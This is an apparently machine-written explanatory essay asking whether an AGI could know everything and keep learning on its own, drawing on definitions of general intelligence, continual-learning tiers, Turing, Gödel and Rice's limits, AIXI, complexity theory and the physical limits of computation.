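# Could an artificial general intelligence know everything and keep learning on its own?

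## What would it mean for an AI to be general, all-knowing and self-taught?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as a typical person. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Popular accounts of either often add that the system would know everything and would keep learning after its release without anyone teaching it. Whether such a machine could exist is hard to answer as a single question because generality, omniscience and continual learning do not imply one another. Generality concerns how many kinds of task a system can do, omniscience concerns how much it knows, and continual learning means gaining and using new knowledge from experience over time while retaining earlier knowledge.

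Generality, knowledge and self-teaching can each occur without the other two. A library holds a great deal of knowledge but can do nothing with it and learns nothing from its readers. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, used it as a counterexample to definitions that equate intelligence with knowledge. They also described a very small program that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times in ten the program takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It starts out knowing nothing and improves for as long as it runs, but it could not draft a contract. Generality on its own looks like an early chatbot that could talk about almost anything, was often wrong, and remembered none of the conversation the next day. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, makes the related point that pocket calculators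 are superhuman but narrow in skill, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

In practice, the properties depend on each other. A system that knew everything on record would be out of date within a day unless it kept learning. Several definitions of AGI also treat some learning as part of generality, so part of the answer depends on which definition is used.

### What counts as general

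Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history and quotes the book's definition, which already included learning to solve problems that the system did not know about at its creation. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people now use the term to mean superintelligence or consciousness.

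The most exact proposal is also the least practical. Legg and Hutter took intelligence to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned that phrase into a number. An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment is anything that answers those actions with observations and a reward, so a card game, a maze and an office job all qualify. The score of an agent $\pi$ is

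$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

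Some such weighting is unavoidable, since nobody can average evenly over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter chose this one to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the rule that prefers the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Under this measure the chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, below the little table-keeping program, because it collects a high reward in chess, a single environment with a small weight, and close to nothing elsewhere.

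The formula therefore measures an agent's reward over its whole lifetime, including while it learns, across every possible task. Knowledge counts only to the extent that it increases reward. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) points out that the score applies to a learner. AIXI, the ideal agent that achieves the maximum score, is a learning algorithm, though no computer can run it exactly. The fair comparison is between AIXI and a model's design and training method together. A finished model should instead be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same training data.

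Legg and Hutter did not know how a human would score on their measure, and suspected that the result might be unimpressive beside some algorithms, because so much of the brain serves the human senses. The score can only be approximated, since no program computes $K$ for every input, and for that reason Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, found it hard to build a practical test from it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weighting. Genewein and colleagues, who rely on the score, concede that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in this one.

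A more usable approach compares machines with people. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine earlier definitions and sets aside those that depend on consciousness or resemblance to the brain, because what a system can do is easier to measure than how it does it. The paper separates generality, the range of tasks a system can do, from performance, how well it does them. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises the top level, "Superhuman", as outperforming 100% of humans. The scale does not count physical tasks or consider whether a system has been put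 to work. Its disregard for practical use distinguishes it from the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which defines AGI by superiority at most economically valuable work.

Morris and colleagues require that a general system can learn new skills, but the requirement doesn't specify whether those skills must last. A system might learn a card game from a page of rules, play it well, and forget it by the next conversation. It would have learned the game in a sense, but many users would be disappointed that it didn't retain it.

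In a later framework, also from Google DeepMind, Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including learning, memory and metacognition. They define learning as acquiring knowledge, skills or understanding through experience, study or instruction, and memory as storing and retrieving information over time. Metacognition is what a system knows about its own thinking and how well it can monitor and control it. They propose comparing a system on each faculty with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. They hypothesise that a significant weakness in any one faculty would leave the system unable to do some tasks that most people can do. They acknowledge that good tests of learning and metacognition are largely missing, which makes those parts of a system's profile the hardest to fill in.

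Genewein and colleagues define AGI as roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks, which they equate with the Competent level. The two standards differ slightly, since the median Portuguese translator can do work that the median adult cannot. Their ASI must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and must do so perhaps ten times faster. They limit the technology to 2010 because a group with unlimited technology could first build a superintelligence and then use it to find the answer. They place universal AI, the theoretical limit that AIXI represents, above ASI.

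The rival scale in *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) reserves its highest level for a system that can take a vague goal and evolve by itself without any human intervention. This makes self-teaching part of the definition of top-level AGI, so the main question left is whether any system could reach that level. It is clearer to treat generality and self-teaching as separate properties and ask about each.

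### What counts as knowing everything

Genewein and colleagues state that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and list limits from logic, complexity theory, physics and imperfect measurement. How much those limits matter depends on which kind of omniscience a person means.

In the strongest sense, an all-knowing AI would know every truth, including facts that left no trace, such as what a particular Roman baker ate on a particular morning, and mathematical truths beyond any given method of proof. In a weaker sense, it could answer every answerable question, meaning any question that some finite calculation or obtainable observation would settle, such as whether a given thousand-digit number is prime or what lies under a given glacier. Some of these answers would still take longer to work out than anyone could wait.

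The weakest kind of omniscience is knowing everything on record. This takes more than storage, because the record contains errors and contradictions, much of it is private, and it grows every hour. Legg and Hutter add that information a system cannot use for a number of purposes is better called data than knowledge. Someone who has memorised a medical textbook in a language he cannot read does not know medicine.

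### Where a model keeps what it learns

Most current discussion concerns large language models. Such a model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose outcome depends on adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually follows, which is about 0.7 if that probability was 50% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the correct answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything. Musser notes that predicting well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world.

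The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good attempts, and the algorithm changes the weights to make similar attempts more likely. When the developer is satisfied with the results, it stops the training and releases the model. The released model is typically frozen, meaning that its weights don't change however many people use it.

A frozen model can still improve within a task. If its context, the text and other input it is given, includes three worked examples, the model will often handle a fourth case correctly. This is called in-context learning. What the model learns this way is lost when the context is cleared, unless the harness stores it. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, keeps notes and skills, and decides what enters the context.

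Experience can therefore come to rest in two places, the weights or the harness. The CLE Team (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, a test of whether AI agents improve across a sequence of office jobs, put both into one rule:

$$(\theta_{n+1},\, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n,\, s_n,\, e_n)$$

At step $n$, the model's weights are $\theta_n$, the harness's stored state is $s_n$, and the new experience is $e_n$. The update procedure $U_n$ takes all three and returns new weights and a new stored state. For a frozen model, only the stored state changes, so the result is $(\theta_n, s_{n+1})$.

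Suppose an office assistant files an expense claim and the accounting program rejects it because the assistant wrote the day before the month. The attempt and the error message together are $e_n$. The harness saves a note, "month first", which becomes part of $s_{n+1}$. A week later, the harness puts the note into the context and the program accepts the claim. If the developer had instead trained the model further on such failures, the lesson would be stored in $\theta_{n+1}$ and the assistant would need no note. People can read and delete a note, but it helps only when the harness retrieves it at the right moment and it fits in the limited context. A change to the weights affects every conversation, and it can disrupt other things the model had learned.

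Whether an assistant with a frozen model and a notebook can learn depends on whether one judges the model alone or the whole system. Burnell and colleagues recommend judging the whole system, tools included, because that is what people use and because its parts are increasingly hard to separate. They acknowledge that this is awkward, like crediting a person with more intelligence for owning a calculator. The CLE Team also counts changes to either the model or the notebook as continual learning, provided that they improve later work and preserve useful earlier abilities. Some of the disagreement over whether today's systems learn after release is probably about what to judge, and disappears once both sides say whether they mean the model or the system.

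### Learning without teachers, acting without watchers

"Unsupervised" can mean learning without supervision or acting without oversight, and the difference matters for safety. Supervision here means that people supply the answers, labels or judgements from which a system learns. Oversight means that people check what the system does and can correct it.

A chess program that improves by playing against itself needs no human teacher, because the rules determine who won, but its engineers can still watch every game and switch it off. A spam filter may be the reverse. People labelled thousands of messages to train it, and now it deletes mail all day with nobody checking. Learning without teachers is therefore different from operating without oversight, and a good argument for one is not an argument for the other.

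Supervision also comes in degrees. Nobody labels the text a language model learns from, but people wrote most of it. In the Legg-Hutter framework, the reward comes from the environment, but the framework doesn't specify who decides what deserves a reward. Human experts wrote 16,125 grading criteria for the Continual Learning Exam, so an agent that revises its work after feedback based on them is still learning from people's judgement. To learn without any supervision, a system needs a verifier, something other than a person that can check whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests.

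Generality does not require working without people, either. Morris and colleagues say that a general system must know when to ask a human for clarification or help.

### Five tiers of learning autonomy

The CLE Team use five cumulative tiers to divide the wide range between a program that saves whatever its programmer told it to save and a machine that runs its own research. The expense assistant can illustrate them.

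At T1, fixed rules determine what the agent learns from, when it updates, and how it keeps and reuses what it learns. The assistant stores every rejected claim because a programmer wrote a rule telling it to. At T2, the agent makes these decisions itself as it works, within one family of tasks and towards goals that others set. The assistant judges which rejections deserve a note, and it rewrites the note when the accounting program changes. At T3, the agent also learns this way in unfamiliar domains, without people designing a new procedure for each, and it keeps and transfers what remains useful. For example, the assistant might move from expenses to customs paperwork.

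T4 extends the process to research. Someone gives the agent a problem, such as why one branch office has so many rejected claims, and the agent breaks it into testable questions, chooses the experiments or analyses, and works out how to check the findings. At T5, the agent also picks the problems and revises its research agenda as verified results come in.

The CLE Team place current work assistants such as Claude Cowork and Codex at T1, with the beginnings of T2, because their memory routines follow a preset design but give the agent some choice about what to keep. "Self-taught" could reasonably describe anything from T2 upwards, so anyone who asks for a self-teaching AI should say which tier they mean. The tiers rank systems by who makes the decisions about learning, not by how good those decisions are, so a T5 agent could independently pursue worthless questions. The scheme does not require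 the weights to change, since all the new knowledge may go into the harness. Oversight is also separate from tier, because a laboratory could review every finding of a T5 system before acting on it.

### What such a system would need

A general system that kept learning would first have to learn from a reasonable amount of its own experience after release. Legg and Hutter observe that trying a vast number of possible solutions may succeed eventually without much intelligence, and that adapting quickly is more impressive. Joscha Bach made a similar point about current models, telling Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet. The system would then have to retain what it had learned, which neural networks do badly when further training overwrites earlier abilities. It would also have to apply lessons from one job to a different one. The Continual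 Learning Exam tests this with sequences of five related assignments, and the best system completed fewer than half of the levels.

A self-taught AI would need to choose what to learn, because most of what happens in a working day is not worth keeping. It would also need to check that what it learns is correct. A false lesson in the notebook returns every time the harness retrieves it, and one in the weights is harder to find. Where no verifier exists, the system can rely only on its own confidence.

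The AI would also need enough resources and time to do all of this. Updates use computing power and energy, and some knowledge comes only from physical experiments. Genewein and colleagues point out that more computing power does not speed up what happens in a living organism or an economy that nobody can simulate precisely enough.

Finally, the system would have to remain testable. Most intelligence tests are static, meaning they sample what the subject can do at one moment. Legg and Hutter argued for dynamic tests, in which the subject works through a series of problems, gets feedback after each and has to adapt, so that the test measures learning directly. Such tests cost more to run. A system that never stops learning may also change before evaluators publish their results. They examine it in state $(\theta_n, s_n)$, but by publication the public may be using $(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1})$.

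## Can any machine answer every question?

No computer can answer every question, and more speed, memory or training would not change that. The British mathematician Alan Turing proved this in 1936. He used the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever, which always has a definite answer.

### The halting problem

Some famous problems can be restated as questions about whether a program halts. Suppose a program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture states that no such number exists, so anyone who could tell whether the program stops could tell whether the conjecture is true. Running the program could disprove the conjecture but not prove it, because a program that has run for a century might still stop the next day.

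Turing's proof assumes that a perfect method exists and derives a contradiction. Call the method H. Given the text of any program and any input, H always finishes, and it outputs "halts" if the program would stop on that input and "runs forever" if it would not. A programmer who had H could write another program, D, that works like this:

1. D receives the text of some program p.
2. D uses H to find out what p would do with its own text as input. (Programs can read programs, much as a word counter can count the words in its own source code.)
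3. If H outputs "halts", D enters an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops.

When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H outputs "halts" for that run and stops if H outputs "runs forever", so H is wrong either way. Every step in building D is routine except the assumption that H exists, so H cannot exist.

The proof does not depend on how H works. A language model running on a computer is a program, so it cannot be H, however it is trained. Further learning does not help, because each update produces another program with its own D.

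A system that keeps learning can still eventually reach the right answer about whether each program stops. Suppose it first answers "runs forever" for every program, keeps each program running in the background, and changes its answer if the program stops. It will change each answer at most once. But it will hold many correct "runs forever" answers that it can never confirm.

### What Rice and Gödel added

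In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice showed that the difficulty of determining whether a program halts extends to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

Suppose a tool could decide, for any program, whether it calculates income tax correctly for every income. To find out whether p stops on input x, a programmer could write a new program that first runs p on x, throws away the result, and then calculates the tax correctly. The new program is a correct tax calculator if and only if p stops on x. The tool could therefore be used to decide whether any program stops on a given input, as H was supposed to do, which is impossible.

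Rice's theorem rules out an automatic checker that is always right about the behaviour of every program. It does not cover facts about a program's text, such as its length, or questions with a time limit, such as whether a program stops within a million steps. It also allows a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". In the 2000s, researchers at Microsoft built a tool of this kind, Terminator, which could prove that many device drivers always finish their work.

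Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 concerns the limits of proof in formal systems. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a program to check any proof in it. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In the form J. Barkley Rosser gave the theorem in 1936, every consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic with addition and multiplication has some arithmetical statement that it can neither prove nor refute. Gödel also showed that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

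Turing's result implies that a system that proves only truths cannot settle every halting question. If it could, a program could search all possible proofs in order of length until it found one that a given program p stops on input x or one that p does not. The search would always end, so this program would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed no program can do. Some programs therefore run forever even though the system cannot prove that they do.

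Gödel's theorem does not identify any truth that is beyond all proof. When a system cannot prove a true statement, mathematicians can add that statement as a new axiom, but the enlarged system then cannot prove some other true statement. The theorem does not apply to some weaker systems. For example, a program can decide every statement in arithmetic that has addition but no multiplication.

A computer cannot have the strongest kind of omniscience, knowledge of every truth. For mathematics, the theorems do not rule out the weaker kind, the ability to answer every question that a finite calculation would settle, since a machine with unlimited time could work through the calculations one by one. However, it would have no general way to recognise the questions that no finite calculation would settle, because it could not always tell a search that will never end from one that needs more time.

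### Is there a set of all truths?

In 1984, the American philosopher Patrick Grim took up a question that Turing and Gödel did not ask, whether "everything there is to know" is a coherent idea. He argued that there can be no set of all truths, relying on Georg Cantor's theorem that every set, even an infinite one, has more subsets than members. For example, three truths form eight subsets, counting the empty subset and the full one.

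Suppose that $T$ is the set of all truths. For each subset $S$ of $T$ there is a truth about $S$, such as that it does or does not contain the truth that snow is white. Different subsets give different truths, so $T$ must contain a separate truth $t_S$ for each of its subsets. Cantor's theorem shows that this is impossible. Let $R$ be the set of every $t_S$ that does not belong to its own $S$. Then $t_R$ belongs to $R$ if and only if it does not. Turing's program D produces the same kind of contradiction.

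In an exchange with Grim published in 1993, the philosopher of religion Alvin Plantinga replied that omniscience does not require a set of all truths. By his definition, a being is omniscient if it knows every proposition that is true. People can talk about every proposition without collecting them in a set, just as mathematicians talk about all sets although no set contains them all. Plantinga added that Grim's own argument relies on claims about all propositions, so Grim cannot reject such claims without undermining that argument. Grim answered that a similar argument counts against any totality of propositions, whether or not it is a set.

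Philosophers still disagree about the central question of whether "every proposition" can have a definite meaning without a definite collection of propositions. Plantinga's definition may be enough to defend the omniscience of a god, but the halting problem already prevents a computer from meeting it.

### The best possible learner

In 1964, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described how a machine with unlimited computing power could learn to make predictions. His method considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$. It then predicts by a weighted vote of these programs.

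Suppose a street lamp is on every other night. The program "alternate" might take 20 bits, and "alternate for 1,000 nights, then stay on" might take 32. Both fit the early nights equally well, but the shorter one has $2^{12}$, or 4,096, times the weight. If the lamp is on for two nights in a row after night 1,000, "alternate" is ruled out and the longer program's share of the total weight rises.

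Solomonoff proved in 1978 that this method makes remarkably few errors if the data come from any process that a program can describe. For a sequence of zeros and ones, take the difference between the probability the method gives to the next digit and the true probability, square it, and add up these squares over an infinite sequence. The expected total is at most

$$\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

where $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the true process $\mu$. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most about 347, however long the sequence continues.

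AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, adds decisions to Solomonoff's predictions. At each step $k$, it chooses the action

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\!\!\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}\!\! 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $e_i$ consists of the observation and the reward $r_i$ that the agent receives at step $i$, and $m$ is the last step it plans for. $U$ is a universal computer, which can run any program. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs $q$ that would produce the agent's whole past and one possible future, given its actions. The other sums average over what might happen, and each "max" picks the best action in response.

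AIXI explores without a separate instruction to do so. If opening an unfamiliar door may reveal a way to get more reward later, its formula includes that benefit. Once the agent is sure enough of what lies behind the door, it has no reason to open it again.

Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent can have a higher Legg-Hutter score, though others can beat it in particular environments. The weights in that score depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. Changing the language alters program lengths by at most a constant. Theorists often ignore this constant, but Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of language could matter in practice.

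Even AIXI is not omniscient. It starts without knowing which environment it is in and has to learn from experience. It considers only computable hypotheses, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so it cannot represent itself or another AIXI as part of the world. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 extension of the theory by Meulemans and others that addresses this limitation.

The halting problem prevents a computer from running Solomonoff's method or AIXI exactly. To add up the weights, a computer would have to know which programs will eventually produce the data and which will run forever without doing so. Running more programs for longer raises its total towards the true value, but it cannot tell in general how far it still has to go. Crude approximations need enormous increases in computing power for modest gains. In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues built a more efficient approximation that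 learned noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a limited form of Pac-Man.

Genewein and colleagues also argue that training a large model to predict internet text can be seen as approximating the same ideal with limited resources. They think this gives some support to the view that current methods could lead to superintelligence, but call the case incomplete and inconclusive.

In 2006, Legg showed in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no short, computable program predicts nearly as well as Solomonoff's method. For any program that predicts the next digit of a sequence of zeros and ones, there is a sequence that always continues with the opposite of its prediction. For example, a program that first predicts 0 and afterwards predicts that the last digit will repeat gets every digit wrong in the simple alternating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

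Anyone with the predictor's code can generate the sequence it predicts worst by adding a few instructions, so the sequence is barely more complex than the predictor. A program that can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ bits must therefore contain about $n$ bits or more itself. Legg also proved that such programs exist for every $n$, but that beyond some level of complexity, a given formal system cannot prove that any particular program is one of them.

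Legg's theorem still allows a short training procedure to produce a powerful predictor, because the complexity can come from the training data, which the procedure encodes in the model's weights. A general learner therefore needs a lot of information, and a clever algorithm cannot replace all of it.

### Answers that cost too much

Many questions have answers that a computer could find in principle but not in any reasonable time. Suppose a hospital draws up a rota by making $n$ yes-or-no choices, each about whether a certain nurse works a certain shift. Every rule links at most three choices, for example "Ana works on Monday night, or Ben does, or Carla does". Deciding whether any rota satisfies all the rules is a problem called 3-SAT. Exhaustive search tries all $2^n$ combinations, so each extra choice doubles the work.

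| Choices ($n$) | Combinations ($2^n$) | Time at a billion checks a second | Time at a billion billion checks a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ | 13 days | a thousandth of a second |
| 100 | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | 40 trillion years | 40,000 years |
| 300 | $2.0 \times 10^{90}$ | $6 \times 10^{73}$ years | $6 \times 10^{64}$ years |

A machine a billion times faster can handle only about 30 more choices in the same time. Scheduling a ward of 21 nurses for two weeks takes almost 300 choices.

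3-SAT can be solved faster than by exhaustive search, but nobody knows how much faster. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check that quickly. A proposed solution to 3-SAT is easy to check, so 3-SAT is in NP. It is also among the hardest problems in NP, in the sense that a fast algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in the class.

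Whether P equals NP has been an open question for more than fifty years. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) reports that most researchers suspect they are not equal. A proof of this would have to cover every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. When a journal article claimed to show that problems like 3-SAT require exhaustive search, Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, objected that it made an unwarranted assumption about all such algorithms. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, from December 2026, notes that the Clay Mathematics Institute still lists the question as unsolved.

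A proof that P equals NP might change little in practice. An algorithm that takes $n^{100}$ steps counts as fast under the definition of P, yet for $n = 300$ it would need about $10^{248}$ steps, far more than exhaustive search. Nicky Mouha, a cryptographer quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026), says nearly all encryption would become breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice. The halting problem is unsolvable whether or not P equals NP.

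The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about hardness, was very probably disproved in 2026. Proposed by Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi in 1999, it states that the time needed for 3-SAT grows at least as fast as $2^{\varepsilon n}$ for some fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved it. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI had checked its proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but that outside experts had yet to examine it. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to help organise an independent review. Williams, a longstanding sceptic of the hypothesis, told AFP that he felt vindicated (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*).

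Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, treat the hypothesis as false. They give the running time of the new algorithms as

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than $n$, but that is enough to refute the hypothesis. They recommend going back to a weaker conjecture from 1990, which is equivalent to saying that no algorithm for 3-SAT can reduce the exponent to $n^{0.99}$, or to $n$ raised to any other fixed power below 1. Many results that relied on the refuted hypothesis still hold with slightly smaller exponents.

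The new algorithms don't help the hospital. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, a preprint written with Anthropic's Claude models, estimates how large a problem must be before Anthropic's method overtakes the best earlier ones. Even after Majdoddin's improvements, that size is about $2^{8.6\text{ billion}}$ variables for general 3-SAT, while the observable universe contains only about $2^{266}$ atoms.

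The episode shows how a conjectured limit differs from a proven one. A better algorithm can disprove a belief that some task must take a very long time, and AI systems may find more such algorithms. But no algorithm can overturn Turing's theorem, because it has been proven.

### How far the limits reach

The British philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that people differ from machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books of 1989 and 1994. They assume, for the sake of argument, that a mathematician's mind works like some formal system $F$. Gödel's method gives a statement $G$ that $F$ cannot prove if $F$ is consistent. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that $G$ is true. She therefore knows something that $F$ cannot prove, so her mind is not $F$, and the same reasoning applies to any other proposed system.

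The standard reply, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that the mathematician has shown less than she thinks. Gödel's reasoning shows that if $F$ is consistent, then $G$ is true, and $F$ can prove this too. To assert $G$ itself, she would have to know that $F$ is consistent, and she has no obvious way to know that if $F$ is a complete description of her own mathematical thinking. Experts have been wrong about the consistency of much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years on a logical foundation for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902.

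Most philosophers and logicians accept this reply, and it means the theorems give people no known advantage over machines. Penrose also proposed that consciousness may depend on physical processes that no computer can simulate. Genewein and colleagues note that his view departs from the widely accepted assumption that a computer could simulate any physical process. Even if he were right, engineers might still be able to build a device that uses those processes.

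We can also infer little about typical cases from the theorems. Turing's proof needs only one program on which H fails, and most programs people write are nothing like D. Complexity theory also usually measures the worst case. According to Quanta Magazine, how often hard problems are actually hard is a separate research question.

A system can often find a good plan long before anyone can prove that the plan is the best one. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. The number of possible round trips has about 99,000 digits, and the general problem of finding the shortest one is as hard as 3-SAT. By June, researchers had shown that no route could be more than about 0.01% shorter than Helsgaun's. In May 2004, they proved that his route was the shortest possible, after a computation that Eurasia Review puts at about 85 years of work for a single computer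 of the time.

There is therefore a great deal of room above human ability. Even so, Genewein and colleagues sort the limits on a superintelligence into six kinds:

- logic, including the halting problem and Gödel's theorem
- complexity, although approximate answers often cost far less than the worst case
- fundamental physics, such as the speed of light and the energy that computation requires
- real time, since some experiments cannot be simulated accurately enough to skip
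- physical manipulation, because building things takes time, energy and materials
- ignorance and imprecise measurement, which restrict both prediction and control

They concede that the list is of little use for predicting whether a superintelligence could achieve particular things, such as curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate.

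## How much of the physical world could a machine observe and predict?

In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of every particle at one moment and every force acting on it. If it could also do the calculations, it would know both the past and the future with certainty. Laplace assumed that the present state of the universe fixes every later one. He also assumed perfect measurements and unlimited calculating power, and he left out the predictor's own effect on the world, which matters for a real machine because it is part of the world it is predicting.

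### A predictor inside the world

David Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved that this last point defeats Laplace even in a clockwork universe. His proof covers measuring instruments, forecasting computers and memories alike. Let $u$ stand for one complete possible history of the universe. An inference device consists of two functions of $u$. The setup $X(u)$ is how someone has configured the device, including which yes-or-no question it has to answer. The conclusion $Y(u)$ is its answer, $+1$ for yes and $-1$ for no. Both depend on $u$ because the device is part of the universe. The device infers a quantity $\Gamma$ if, for every value $\gamma$ that $\Gamma$ can take, there is a setup $x$ that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is $\Gamma$ equal to $\gamma$?":

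$$X(u)=x \;\Rightarrow\; \big[\,Y(u)=1 \iff \Gamma(u)=\gamma\,\big]$$

In this sense, a thermometer infers the temperature if its owner can set it to answer "Is it 20 degrees?", or the same question about any other temperature, and the answer is always correct.

Every device has at least one quantity it cannot infer, namely the opposite of its own conclusion $Y$, written $\Gamma=-Y$. To answer "Is $\Gamma$ equal to 1?" correctly, the device would have to conclude $+1$ exactly when it concludes $-1$.

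Wolpert also gives a version about the future. Suppose a computer displays "yes" or "no" at noon, and let $H$ be the set of all states the universe could be in at midnight if the computer displayed "yes". The computer must answer whether the universe will be outside $H$ at midnight. If it displays "yes", the universe will be inside $H$. If it displays "no", the universe will be outside $H$, because different states of a clockwork universe never turn into the same one. The computer is wrong either way, even if a programmer has loaded the correct answer into it beforehand.

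The contradiction resembles the one in Turing's halting problem, but it does not depend on how the machine calculates. Wolpert's later *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) extends the limits to hypothetical devices that are more powerful than any computer or can send signals faster than light. He also proved that a universe can contain at most one "strong" inference device, his equivalent of a universal computer.

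Wolpert says that Laplace was wrong only "in a limited sense". The device fails on a question about its own answer, which a second computer could in principle answer correctly. For any single quantity, a device that infers it is mathematically possible, though it may be impossible to build. The theorem therefore rules out a machine that knows everything about its own universe, but it has little bearing on whether a machine could forecast rain or an election.

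### How much computing physics allows

Laplace's predictor would need memory and energy, and physics limits what any machine can do with them. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found in 1961 that erasing one bit of information at temperature $T$ releases at least this much energy as heat:

$$E \ge k_B T \ln 2$$

Here $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Seth Lloyd explains the reason in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. The basic laws of motion never merge two different states into one, so the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the random movement of molecules.

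At 27 °C the minimum energy for erasing a bit is about $2.9\times10^{-21}$ joules. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts the energy for switching one logic gate in a modern chip at between $10^{-16}$ and $10^{-13}$ joules, or 35,000 to 35 million times the minimum. Fetching a bit from main memory takes about $5\times10^{-12}$ joules, more than a billion times the minimum. The minimum applies only to erasure. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could carry out any calculation in reversible steps, which in principle need not give off any heat.

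The Bekenstein bound limits how much information fits in a region of space. *Dimensional Equations of Entropy* (2015) states it as

$$S \le \frac{2\pi k_B R E}{\hbar c}$$

where $S$ is the entropy of a system, $R$ the radius of a sphere that encloses it, $E$ its total energy including its mass, $\hbar$ the reduced Planck constant and $c$ the speed of light. Dividing by $k_B\ln 2$ turns entropy into bits. For one kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, the limit is about $1.6\times10^{42}$ bits. Only black holes reach it.

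Physicists have disagreed about what the bound covers. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) explains that some quantum fields in a closed box have negative energy, which breaks the formula if $E$ counts only the fields. Jacob Bekenstein insisted on counting the energy of the whole system, including the walls, but the radius of that system is unclear. His paper *How does the entropy/information bound work?* (2008) argues that several supposed counterexamples obey the bound.

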